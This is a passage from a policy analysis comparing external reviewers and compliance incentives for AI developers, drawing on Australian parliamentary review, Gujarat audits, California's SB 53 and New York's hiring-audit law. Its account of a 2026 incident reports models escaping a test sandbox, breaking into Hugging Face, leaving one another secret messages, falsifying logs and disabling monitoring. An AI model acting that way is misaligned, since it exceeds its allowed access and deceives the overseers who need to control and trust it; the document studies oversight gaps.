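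Because METR agreed with the main conclusion, we also can't tell how independent it would be if it disagreed. The PJCHR looked independent for its first 33 reports, and the difficulty began when its findings became inconvenient. We would learn more about METR's independence if it said publicly that Anthropic had badly underestimated a risk and Anthropic then invited it back.

### Government institutes

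Government institutes don't need a developer's money or goodwill to stay open. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States followed. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards.

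The institutes had access because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that expects a bad result could offer less time, a weaker version of the model or no access. The European Union's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

Institutes also depend on the governments that run them. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security. The US government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more industry-friendly mission. Ministers are entitled to change a public body's priorities, but an institute that reports an unwelcome risk is in a similar position to an Australian committee chair, because the people who may dislike the finding can choose the institute's next leader.

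A government may delay a release even if its institute can't, as American officials did in June 2026. The institute's influence then depends on whether officials listen to it and whether they have other reasons to delay a model, such as trade or a dispute with the company.

### The auditors Illinois will require

From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors. The state's rules on fees and financial interests prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they don't remove the main problem in Gujarat, where an auditor who reported a violation could lose the next year's work. Because there are only a few large developers, an AI auditor that lost one client could lose a large share of its business.

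Illinois auditors will have better access than most reviewers, but the state will receive only a redacted copy of their report, so its officials will struggle to repeat the audit.

The state could borrow more from the Gujarat experiment by approving a list of auditors, assigning them to developers at random and paying them from a levy on the industry. A second auditor could repeat a sample of the tests. This would work best for claims that someone can measure again, such as how often a safeguard blocks requests for help with a weapon. It would be harder to check whether a developer had judged a remaining risk correctly, because two honest experts might disagree.

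The shortage of experts is another obstacle to independence. One contributor to the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues moved to Anthropic and another to California's state office, and one of the report's advisers has since joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a former employee may know where to look for problems. But a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and a ban on financial interests may not cover the prospect of a job.

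### The reviewers compared

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can see | Whether it can publish | Whether it can delay the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJCHR | Parliament, from party nominations; the chair must be a government member | Parliament | The bill, the statement and whatever the minister supplies | Yes | No, for bills |
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory's pollution | Reports to the regulator | No; the regulator can close a factory |
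| Gujarat auditors, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The factory's pollution | Reports to the regulator | No; the regulator can close a factory |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | Test results and briefings from managers | Its proceedings are confidential | Yes |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | The risk report and whatever else Anthropic shares | Yes | No |
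| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government | What developers agree to share | Yes, within its agreements with developers | No |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | No |

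## When review happens relative to the decision

Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights (PJCHR) finishes reviewing most bills before Parliament votes on them, but it often misses the vote on bills that concern it. Even a prompt report comes after Cabinet has approved the policy. AI developers also make many important choices before outsiders see anything. California's SB 53 requires a public report on a model only at release, when the developer's staff may already have used the model for months. After OpenAI's models attacked another company during an internal test in 2026, a state official said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

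### Late for 60% of bills, or for fewer than 10%

In a study of 2019 to 2021 written for the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian advocacy group, Adam Fletcher counted 72 bills of concern. Four passed before the committee had published anything about them and another 39 passed before its final report, so the committee finished too late for 43 of the 72 bills, or 60%. But Fletcher and Coles say that the same committee has consistently reported on more than 90% of bills since 2016 while they were still before Parliament.

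Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. Fletcher and Coles count all bills, including the roughly three-quarters that need no comment. The committee can finish with a harmless bill on first review, but one that limits someone's rights takes longer because the committee writes to the minister and waits for an answer.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 213 | About 253 | 223 |
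| Passed before the committee's first comment | 9 | 21 | Not given |
| Passed before its final comment | Not given | 24 | 20 |

The 2020 total is an estimate, based on the statement that 21 bills made up 8.3% of that year's bills. These figures give about 689 bills over the three years. If all 43 of Adam Fletcher's late cases were among them, they would make up only about 6%. The committee could have been on time for the other 94% and still have missed most of the bills of concern.

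The two figures also measure different things. Fletcher and Coles seem to base their claim of more than 90% on the committee's first comment, which may be only a list of questions. They also give some figures for final comments, which are nearly as high. In 2021, 203 of the 223 bills (91%) were still before Parliament when the committee finished.

Their count for 2020 may be slightly low, though. They write that all 24 of the late bills that year passed within seven days of introduction. But Adam Fletcher describes a welfare bill that the government introduced in October 2020 and Parliament passed on 10 December, two months before the committee's final report. That bill took more than a month to pass, so it can't be one of the 24. It may have been left out of both the 2020 and 2021 totals because the committee didn't finish with it until 2021.

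The 60% figure has a different weakness. Adam Fletcher's total consists of the 43 late cases and the 29 bills that passed unamended after an adverse final report. It seems to leave out bills that the committee questioned and then accepted in time after a good answer from the minister, and including them would lower the percentage. The 60% is still a better measure of whether review could have changed a bad law, because finishing on time with a harmless bill doesn't protect anyone.

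The committee finished reviewing the welfare bill after it had passed. The government had been testing a debit card that held back up to 80% of a person's welfare payments so that they couldn't spend the money on alcohol or gambling. The bill made the scheme permanent in the trial areas. In November 2020 the committee asked why the government hadn't waited for the trial to finish, and what evidence there was that the card worked. The minister replied on 17 December, a week after the bill had passed, and didn't answer all the questions. In February the committee found that the scheme disproportionately affected Indigenous Australians and that doubts remained about whether it was justified, but said it would make "no further comment" because the bill had passed.

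The committee itself used to cause some of the delays. In 2014, 24.8% of bills passed before it first commented on them. It generally met only in weeks when both Houses were sitting, and it often put off complicated bills because it had just one day to review them before a meeting. Since the pandemic began, it has also met and published reports between sittings. But even if it had worked faster, it could not have commented in time on the 15 bills in 2020 that passed both Houses on the day the government introduced them.

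### What the government settles before it introduces a bill

Even a committee that reported the day after a bill's introduction would be too late to influence the main choices. The Parliament of Australia's *Developing a culture of respect for human rights*, a chapter of the committee's 2024 report on protecting human rights, explains that Cabinet usually approves the policy behind a significant bill before government lawyers draft the text. The finished draft doesn't normally go back to Cabinet. If the lawyers need a small change in policy, the minister can write to the Prime Minister for approval.

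Ministers may not hear about human rights when they could most easily choose a different policy. Cabinet submissions don't formally have to discuss rights, and the standard template doesn't call for the statement of compatibility. The Attorney-General's Department can add a comment about rights, but the inquiry couldn't establish how often it does.

Suppose Cabinet agrees to save money by cancelling the payments of people who miss appointments. An official who writes the statement of compatibility six months later can suggest a longer warning period or a better appeal process. But if the official thinks a text message reminder would work as well as cancellation, ministers would have to reconsider a policy they have already agreed on, and a saving they may already have counted, to adopt it.

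Some Australian governments consider rights earlier. In Victoria, a department must describe a proposal's effects on rights when it asks Cabinet for approval in principle, and Cabinet later approves the finished bill together with its statement of compatibility. The Australian Capital Territory sends most draft Cabinet submissions to its independent Human Rights Commissioner for confidential comment. Its government told the inquiry that human rights had at times "significantly shaped policy direction". We want early review to have this effect, but the government was describing its own work, and outsiders can't compare the confidential drafts with the published bills.

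Early review can also make it harder for the reviewer to speak publicly. A lawyer for the Australian Human Rights Commission asked how forthright the commission could be about a bill after privately negotiating changes to it. An outside evaluator who sees an AI model early under a confidentiality agreement could have the same problem.

### How the committee bought time on ParentsNext

The committee can get more time on delegated rules by giving a "protective" notice of a motion to disallow them, as it did in its aged-care inquiry. The notice keeps the veto available for up to 15 more sitting days (days when the House meets).

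The committee did the same in 2021 for the rule that made ParentsNext compulsory for some parents on welfare, who could be required to study, attend playgroups or see a counsellor. It published its first questions on 24 February. On 11 March the minister replied that the government had suspended payments to a third of the participants, for an average of five days. The committee decided to hold an inquiry but couldn't finish it before the deadline for a veto. On 11 May Senator Pat Dodson gave notice on the committee's behalf, which moved the deadline to 11 August.

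The committee received 39 submissions, held a hearing in June and published its report on 4 August, a week before the new deadline. It then withdrew its notice and left the decision to Parliament. Dodson took over the motion in a personal capacity and put it to the Senate on the last possible day. The motion would have struck out the parts of the rule that Dodson opposed, but it failed on a tied vote of 16 to 16.

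The protective notice served its purpose, because senators could read a full report while they could still act on it. It didn't guarantee that they would agree with the report, and it didn't help parents during the inquiry, since a rule of this kind stays in force until a House vetoes it.

The PJCHR has no similar way to delay a bill, although it sometimes benefits from another committee's delay. In May 2020, the government introduced a bill on the intelligence agency ASIO's questioning powers and sent it to the intelligence and security committee the same day. Parliament couldn't debate the bill until that committee reported in December. The PJCHR published its findings in August, nearly four months before the vote.

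### The proposal to hold bills back

In 2023 the Attorney-General asked the PJCHR to examine Australia's whole system for protecting human rights. The committee received 338 submissions and reported on 30 May 2024, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Australia's Human Rights Framework*.

The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted no bills, except urgent ones, to pass before the committee's final report. In Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into Australia's Human Rights Framework* (2024), the committee recommended a narrower rule. It would propose a list of bills that needed detailed review, with a reporting date for each. If the House or Senate agreed to the list, those bills couldn't go beyond their second reading, the main debate on a bill, until the day after the committee reported. Other bills could proceed as usual.

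This is a sensible way to address the problem in the 2019–2021 figures, since only a small share of bills were both worrying and late. But any member could propose changing the list or bringing a date forward, and a government with a majority in the House of Representatives could win that vote, though it would at least have to do so publicly.

The committee also wanted to involve experts earlier. It recommended a human rights unit in each department and a central Human Rights Office that would see early drafts of all bills and review their statements of compatibility.

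The government had three months to respond, according to Environmental Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group. The inquiry's most important recommendation was a national Human Rights Act, which the government rejected, according to the Daily Aus headline *Human Rights Act proposed by Committee, rejected by Government*. Eighteen months after the inquiry, Parliament could still pass a bill without waiting for the committee, as it did with the bill that allowed some suspects' welfare payments to be cancelled.

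Even the proposed rule might have missed that power. The government added it by amendment, so the committee might not have put the original bill on its list.

### From training to the system card

A frontier model also goes through several stages before the public receives a report on it. The table shows what SB 53 requires of a large developer at each stage.

| Stage | What the developer decides | What it must tell outsiders about the model |
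|---|---|---|
| Training | What data to use and which abilities to encourage | Nothing specific to the model |
| Testing and internal use | Who can use the model, with what tools and safeguards | A confidential summary for the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Release | Whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards | A public transparency report, which can be part of a system card |
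| After release | Whether to change, restrict or withdraw it | A new report if it releases a substantially modified version |

The developer must also report critical safety incidents at any stage.

Training is roughly comparable to the Cabinet stage of a bill. If a developer discovers dangerous knowledge in a model just before release, it can still add filters or delay the release, but removing the knowledge may require repeating expensive training.

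According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as release. Thousands of employees and several outside testing firms could therefore use a model for months before a public report was due. If the developer sends the state a confidential summary every three months, it could start using a model internally just after one summary and continue for almost three months before the state hears about it.

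In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, some developers published their reports well after release. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI also took about three weeks to publish a system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. Under SB 53, a large developer that left such a gap for a new frontier model could now be fined.

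The gaps from 2026 are shorter and harder to classify. Google released its updated Deep Think mode seven days before it published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which probably powered that mode. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra's system card ready at release but updated it six times within the month. A deadline at release can get a document published sooner without giving the developer's staff more time to check it.

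Publishing a safety report on the day of release also gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. The PJCHR has usually had at least a few weeks between a bill's introduction and the final vote. To give outsiders the same chance, an AI developer would have to share its report before committing to a release date.

### Fitting a three-month review between releases

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at most 64 days later. A three-month review that began the day GPT-5.6 came out would have ended in October at the earliest, weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release.

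DeepMind expected its case to cover new versions of the model for four months, so a three-month review would have used up most of that time even if it had started immediately. But the six reviewers worked part-time. Their four person-months come to about 14 working days each, so they could have finished in three weeks working full-time. They would have needed the documents at the start and quick answers to their questions, but three weeks is a realistic time to allow before a major release.

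Reviewers could also do part of the work in advance. DeepMind's comparison between AI systems and human employees didn't depend on any one model's test scores. Reviewers could examine an argument like this once, then concentrate on each later model's test results and any changes in how the company uses it. They would have to re-examine the argument if a new model's abilities made the comparison less convincing.

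### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability with the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information about the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

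SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 had a system card, but the law doesn't require a developer's system card to explain how securely it runs its tests. Publishing faster at release wouldn't have solved the problem, because the dangerous activity took place inside the company.

The duty to report critical safety incidents applies before release, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But most reportable categories require injury or catastrophic harm. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

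The best argument that OpenAI had to report the incident concerns deception, the only category of reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm. The Act excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

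METR later found that the models had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the company's monitoring. This category also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that it didn't. METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing, so the official may not have considered the falsified logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the law covered this incident.

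California's legislature narrowed these duties shortly before it passed the bill. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the amendments limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with the confidential summaries. The changes reduced the number of reports companies would have to make, but also removed some of the most useful warnings. A report that a model escaped from a test without injuring anyone would give officials a chance to ask for better controls before the next test.

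Even if the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering it to tell the state. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to find the weakness in the test environment before the test began. SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to look for such weaknesses.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate after the attack, but on limited terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from their report about what the models did, but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped the test earlier.

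State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might have exposed weak test controls, but if OpenAI had built a new test environment in May, an auditor who visited in January could not have inspected it.

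In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. That month, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the state needed to ensure it received enough information about serious incidents.

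Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. KQED had warned in July that silence from other developers didn't mean they had nothing to disclose.

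## Why organisations comply on paper only

An organisation complies only on paper when it produces the document a rule requires and carries on as before. Researchers call this ritual or symbolic compliance, and three well-known theories explain how it can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. Financial incentives can also lead to it. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest AI developer that could be fined, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a release. Lawsuits, such as California's current suit against OpenAI under two older laws, can make weak safety practices more expensive, but they can also lead companies to promise less.

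### Three theories of ritual compliance

The oldest of the three theories comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They asked why organisations have so many offices, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that people ignored them in their daily work. They argued that an organisation gains legitimacy from having the structures that the public, the courts and its funders expect, whether or not those structures help.

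Organisations are expected to adopt general structures and rules, but their work is full of special cases, so following every rule would get in the way. Checking closely whether people followed the rules would be awkward too, because, according to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, it "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Organisations therefore separate their formal structure from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into ceremonies. In one of their examples, hospitals promise to treat patients, not to cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. People inside and outside the organisation assume good faith and overlook discrepancies.

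This theory predicts the most decoupling where outsiders can't easily judge the product. It is much harder to tell what a school has taught than to inspect a car, and judging the safety of a frontier model is closer to judging the school. The theory also predicts that companies in an industry will have similar formal structures but quite different practices. The twelve AI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded fit the prediction about formal structures, since most explained who makes decisions and none properly defined how much risk was acceptable. But a company might also leave out a risk limit because it doesn't know how to set one.

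*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes how auditing spread through British hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors can't watch all the work, so they mostly check the organisation's own system for checking itself, and the organisation has to produce forms, indicators and signatures for them to audit. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. A compliance office might deal with the auditors and shield everyone else from them, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Or the audit might change how staff work, so that they put work that leaves a good record ahead of work that matters. He also noticed that when auditors miss a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

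Power's later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), argues that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them. For example, a hospital that starts recording infections to satisfy an auditor may discover that one ward has a problem.

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights legislation. Congress had banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the proper way to comply. Judges then began to accept these measures as evidence of compliance. Edelman later used the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which regulated organisations help decide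 what the law means.

*When Organizations Rule* (2011) examined 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' compliance structures, such as complaints procedures, often without asking whether they worked. Since 1998, American employers have been able to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care, typically through a complaints procedure, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use it.

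Some compliance structures do have an effect. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly examined 708 American workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Employers that made specific people responsible for diversity went on to have more women and black people in management, while diversity training had little effect.

If a law required every AI developer to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, Meyer and Rowan would expect a safety team to write an impressive testing policy while the product team kept to its release dates. Power would expect the testers to favour experiments that produce tidy records over a messy trial in a real laboratory. Edelman would expect the industry's usual test to become the legal definition of an adequate one, however easy it was. The process Edelman describes has already begun, since SB 53 requires a framework of the kind that the leading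 developers had designed for themselves. The next step would be for a judge to treat the existence of a framework as proof of reasonable care.

All three theories are hard to disprove from documents alone. A vague framework could come from a company that ignores safety or from a good safety team that writes badly.

### What a delay costs and what a fine costs

Companies also weigh up the money. Let *C* be the cost of the delay or change that real compliance would require. Let *F* be the fine for a breach, *L* the cost of other legal liability, and *R* the loss of customers and investors. If *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and makes the company pay for it, then a company that cares only about money will comply in substance when:

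*p* × (*F* + *L* + *R*) > *C*

SB 53's framework duties start at annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If delaying a release cost a developer at that threshold all of its revenue, avoiding a fine it was sure to receive would financially justify a delay of about 18 hours. If the chance of the fine were 10%, avoiding it would justify a delay of less than two hours.

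That exaggerates the cost of most delays, because customers would keep paying for the company's existing models. If the new model would have added 10% to revenue, each day's delay would cost about $137,000. The table shows how large the total loss from a breach (*F* + *L* + *R*) would have to be for compliance to pay. A full-time outside review of a safety case might take roughly three weeks.

| Delay needed to comply | Cost of the delay | Loss needed if *p* is 5% | If *p* is 25% | If *p* is 100% |
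|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, at 10% of revenue | $0.14 million | $2.7 million | $0.55 million | $0.14 million |
| One week, at 10% of revenue | $0.96 million | $19 million | $3.8 million | $0.96 million |
| Three weeks, at 10% of revenue | $2.9 million | $58 million | $12 million | $2.9 million |
| Three weeks, at all revenue | $29 million | $575 million | $115 million | $29 million |

A single $1 million fine is enough in only three of these twelve cases. In the others, the company would also have to fear a second fine, a lawsuit or a loss of business.

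The chance of paying a penalty, *p*, is probably well below 100%. If there is a 30% chance that a breach is discovered, a 50% chance that the Attorney General then sues and a 70% chance that the state wins, *p* is about 10%. Nobody outside the government knows the real numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, the state's justice department would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

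A fixed maximum fine also matters less as a company grows. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover comes to about 11 days of revenue for any large company. A fine of that size could justify a serious delay if the company expected to be caught.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. A rival might release first and keep the customers, which would make a delay more expensive than the lost days alone. A court might find many violations, while the table is based on one. A company's reputation can also suffer without any legal finding, so using one value of *p* for every kind of loss is a simplification. And some people who run AI companies want their models to be safe. The inequality shows how much the law adds to that motive, which is very little when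 the fine is small and detection is unlikely.

### How candour can cost a company

A developer can also reduce its expected penalty by promising less. Suppose one company writes in its framework that two outside teams will each test every new model for ten days, while another writes that it will "seek external input where appropriate". The first company releases a model after giving one of its teams only nine days, so it has broken its framework and could face a fine. The second releases a model without consulting anybody and can say that outside input wasn't appropriate this time. The first company's model has had far more testing, but because of the risk of a fine, its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording for next year.

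OpenAI has already benefited from loose wording in its disputes with the Midas Project.

A company that warns frankly about the dangers of its products runs a similar risk, because it gives plaintiffs more to quote than a company that keeps quiet. In November 2026 four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own statements as evidence that they know their products are dangerous. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's registration statement for a share sale, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

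The share-sale document also shows how a law can reward disclosure. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a document, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. This produces long lists in which readers struggle to tell likely dangers from remote ones. A duty to disclose can therefore lead to boilerplate too, though it gives the company less reason to hide the worst case.

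Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could offer the same leniency to a developer that promptly reported falling short of its framework, while keeping full penalties for one that concealed it. SB 53's narrower protection covers statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a company that breaks a precise promise and admits it.

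### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He relied on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. He did not seek fines under SB 53. One reason may be that a state official had already said the attack fell below that law's reporting threshold. The older laws also let a judge order a company to change what it does.

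The fraud part of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI broke its internal policies, removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, and in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

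California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General also says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

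OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

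Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. That is a fair objection to suing only OpenAI, but not to the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing. His point about transparency is more relevant to developers' incentives. Boone notes that the state cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If developers conclude that publishing such findings mainly helps the people suing them, they may publish fewer. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding incidents, so not publishing would also have been risky.

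Vague wording may help OpenAI with the fraud claim. Its lawyers could argue that a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" is too general to mislead anyone, whereas a promise that no test model could reach the internet would be easy to prove false. Vague wording would help much less with the nuisance claim, because the state can argue that the testing endangered the public whatever the company said about it. There is a loose precedent in California, where an appeals court in 2017 upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million two years later. It is less clear whether a judge will treat risky software tests the same way.

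The civil penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how a judge counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for every proven violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. But a judge can also count misleading statements as violations. In 2020 a California court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. The state is also seeking restitution and any profits from the alleged violations by the OpenAI defendants.

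The suit makes *L* in the inequality larger and much harder to predict. Other developers now have a reason to check that their public assurances match their practice. They could improve the practice, but it is cheaper to have a lawyer edit the assurances.

### Whether courts help

Australia's federal scheme has almost no *L*, because nobody can ask a court to strike down an Act for breaching the seven treaties. Williams and Reynolds blame this for part of the scheme's poor results and recommend a national human rights act that gives judges a role. The former committee employee who replied to them online doubted that this would fix the problem. The commenter said that courts in Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) already have a role but had not done much to supervise lawmaking, and that legislators had not responded much to the concerns the courts raised.

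| | What courts can do | Formal findings against legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, federal | They can't test Acts against the treaties | None |
| Victoria | Declare an Act inconsistent with rights; review officials' conduct | One, in 2010, which the High Court of Australia set aside in 2011 |
| ACT | Declare an Act incompatible; hear claims against public authorities | The first in 2010, six years after the territory's Human Rights Act |
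| United Kingdom | Declare an Act incompatible; hear claims against public authorities | More than 40 by 2024, about ten of them overturned on appeal |

A declaration leaves the Act in force in all of these places. It notifies the legislature of a problem, and the legislature decides what to do.

The record in Victoria and the ACT supports the commenter's view of legislation. Judges there have made so few declarations that a minister drafting a bill has little reason to fear one. But the table leaves out cases about what officials do with their powers. In late 2016, after riots damaged a youth detention centre, the Victorian government moved some teenagers into a unit of a maximum-security adult prison. The state's Supreme Court found this unlawful. The government made a new legal order, but in May 2017 the court ruled against that too, partly because the government had not properly considered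 the children's rights. The teenagers then left the prison, so the court's power directly affected them, even though it didn't improve a bill or a statement of compatibility.

British courts have had more influence on the laws themselves. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The Home Secretary had signed a positive statement for the bill after formally suspending part of the right to liberty. In December 2004 the country's highest court declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. A few months later, Parliament replaced it with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and could also apply to British citizens. Parliament or the government has also changed the law after most other such declarations that survived appeal.

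Even so, a government can resist a court ruling if it is willing to accept the political consequences. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 that Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners breached the Convention, and a Scottish court declared the same in 2007. British governments resisted for a decade and then made only minor administrative changes.

Domestic judges may explain only part of the difference between Britain and Australia, because British ministers also answer to an international court and Britain has had its system for longer than any of the Australian governments. Still, the comparison suggests that courts help most when someone with a concrete injury can sue over what an organisation has done, and that they do less to improve the document written beforehand. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a company attacked by an escaped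 model must seek a remedy under other laws.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City tried mandatory audits of AI before any state did. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, but it doesn't have to stop using the tool if the results are bad.

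The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that rejects most applicants with low scores could still say that its recruiters considered each score alongside the applicant's CV. The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

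For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. We can't calculate a compliance rate from these counts, because some of the employers may not have used a tool the law covers. An employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt would look the same as one that really was.

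Employers had good reasons to decide that they were exempt. Publishing an audit that showed the tool selecting far fewer black applicants than white ones could help someone sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing was up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counted as a separate violation. Fines could exceed $500,000 over a full year, but the chance of having to pay them was very low.

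In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

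Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that a computer scored the application, let alone that the employer skipped an audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found that, much as Edelman would have predicted, its unclear definitions had left auditors, software sellers and employers to decide what it meant in practice.

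SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem because it defines large developers by computing power and revenue, which are hard to reinterpret. But developers still judge for themselves whether a model is "substantially modified" and whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### Employees who report problems

People who work at a company can raise *p* more than any outside watchdog, because they see what happened before anyone wrote it up. In the table above, raising *p* from 5% to 25% cuts the loss needed to justify a three-week delay from $58 million to $12 million, even if the fine stays the same.

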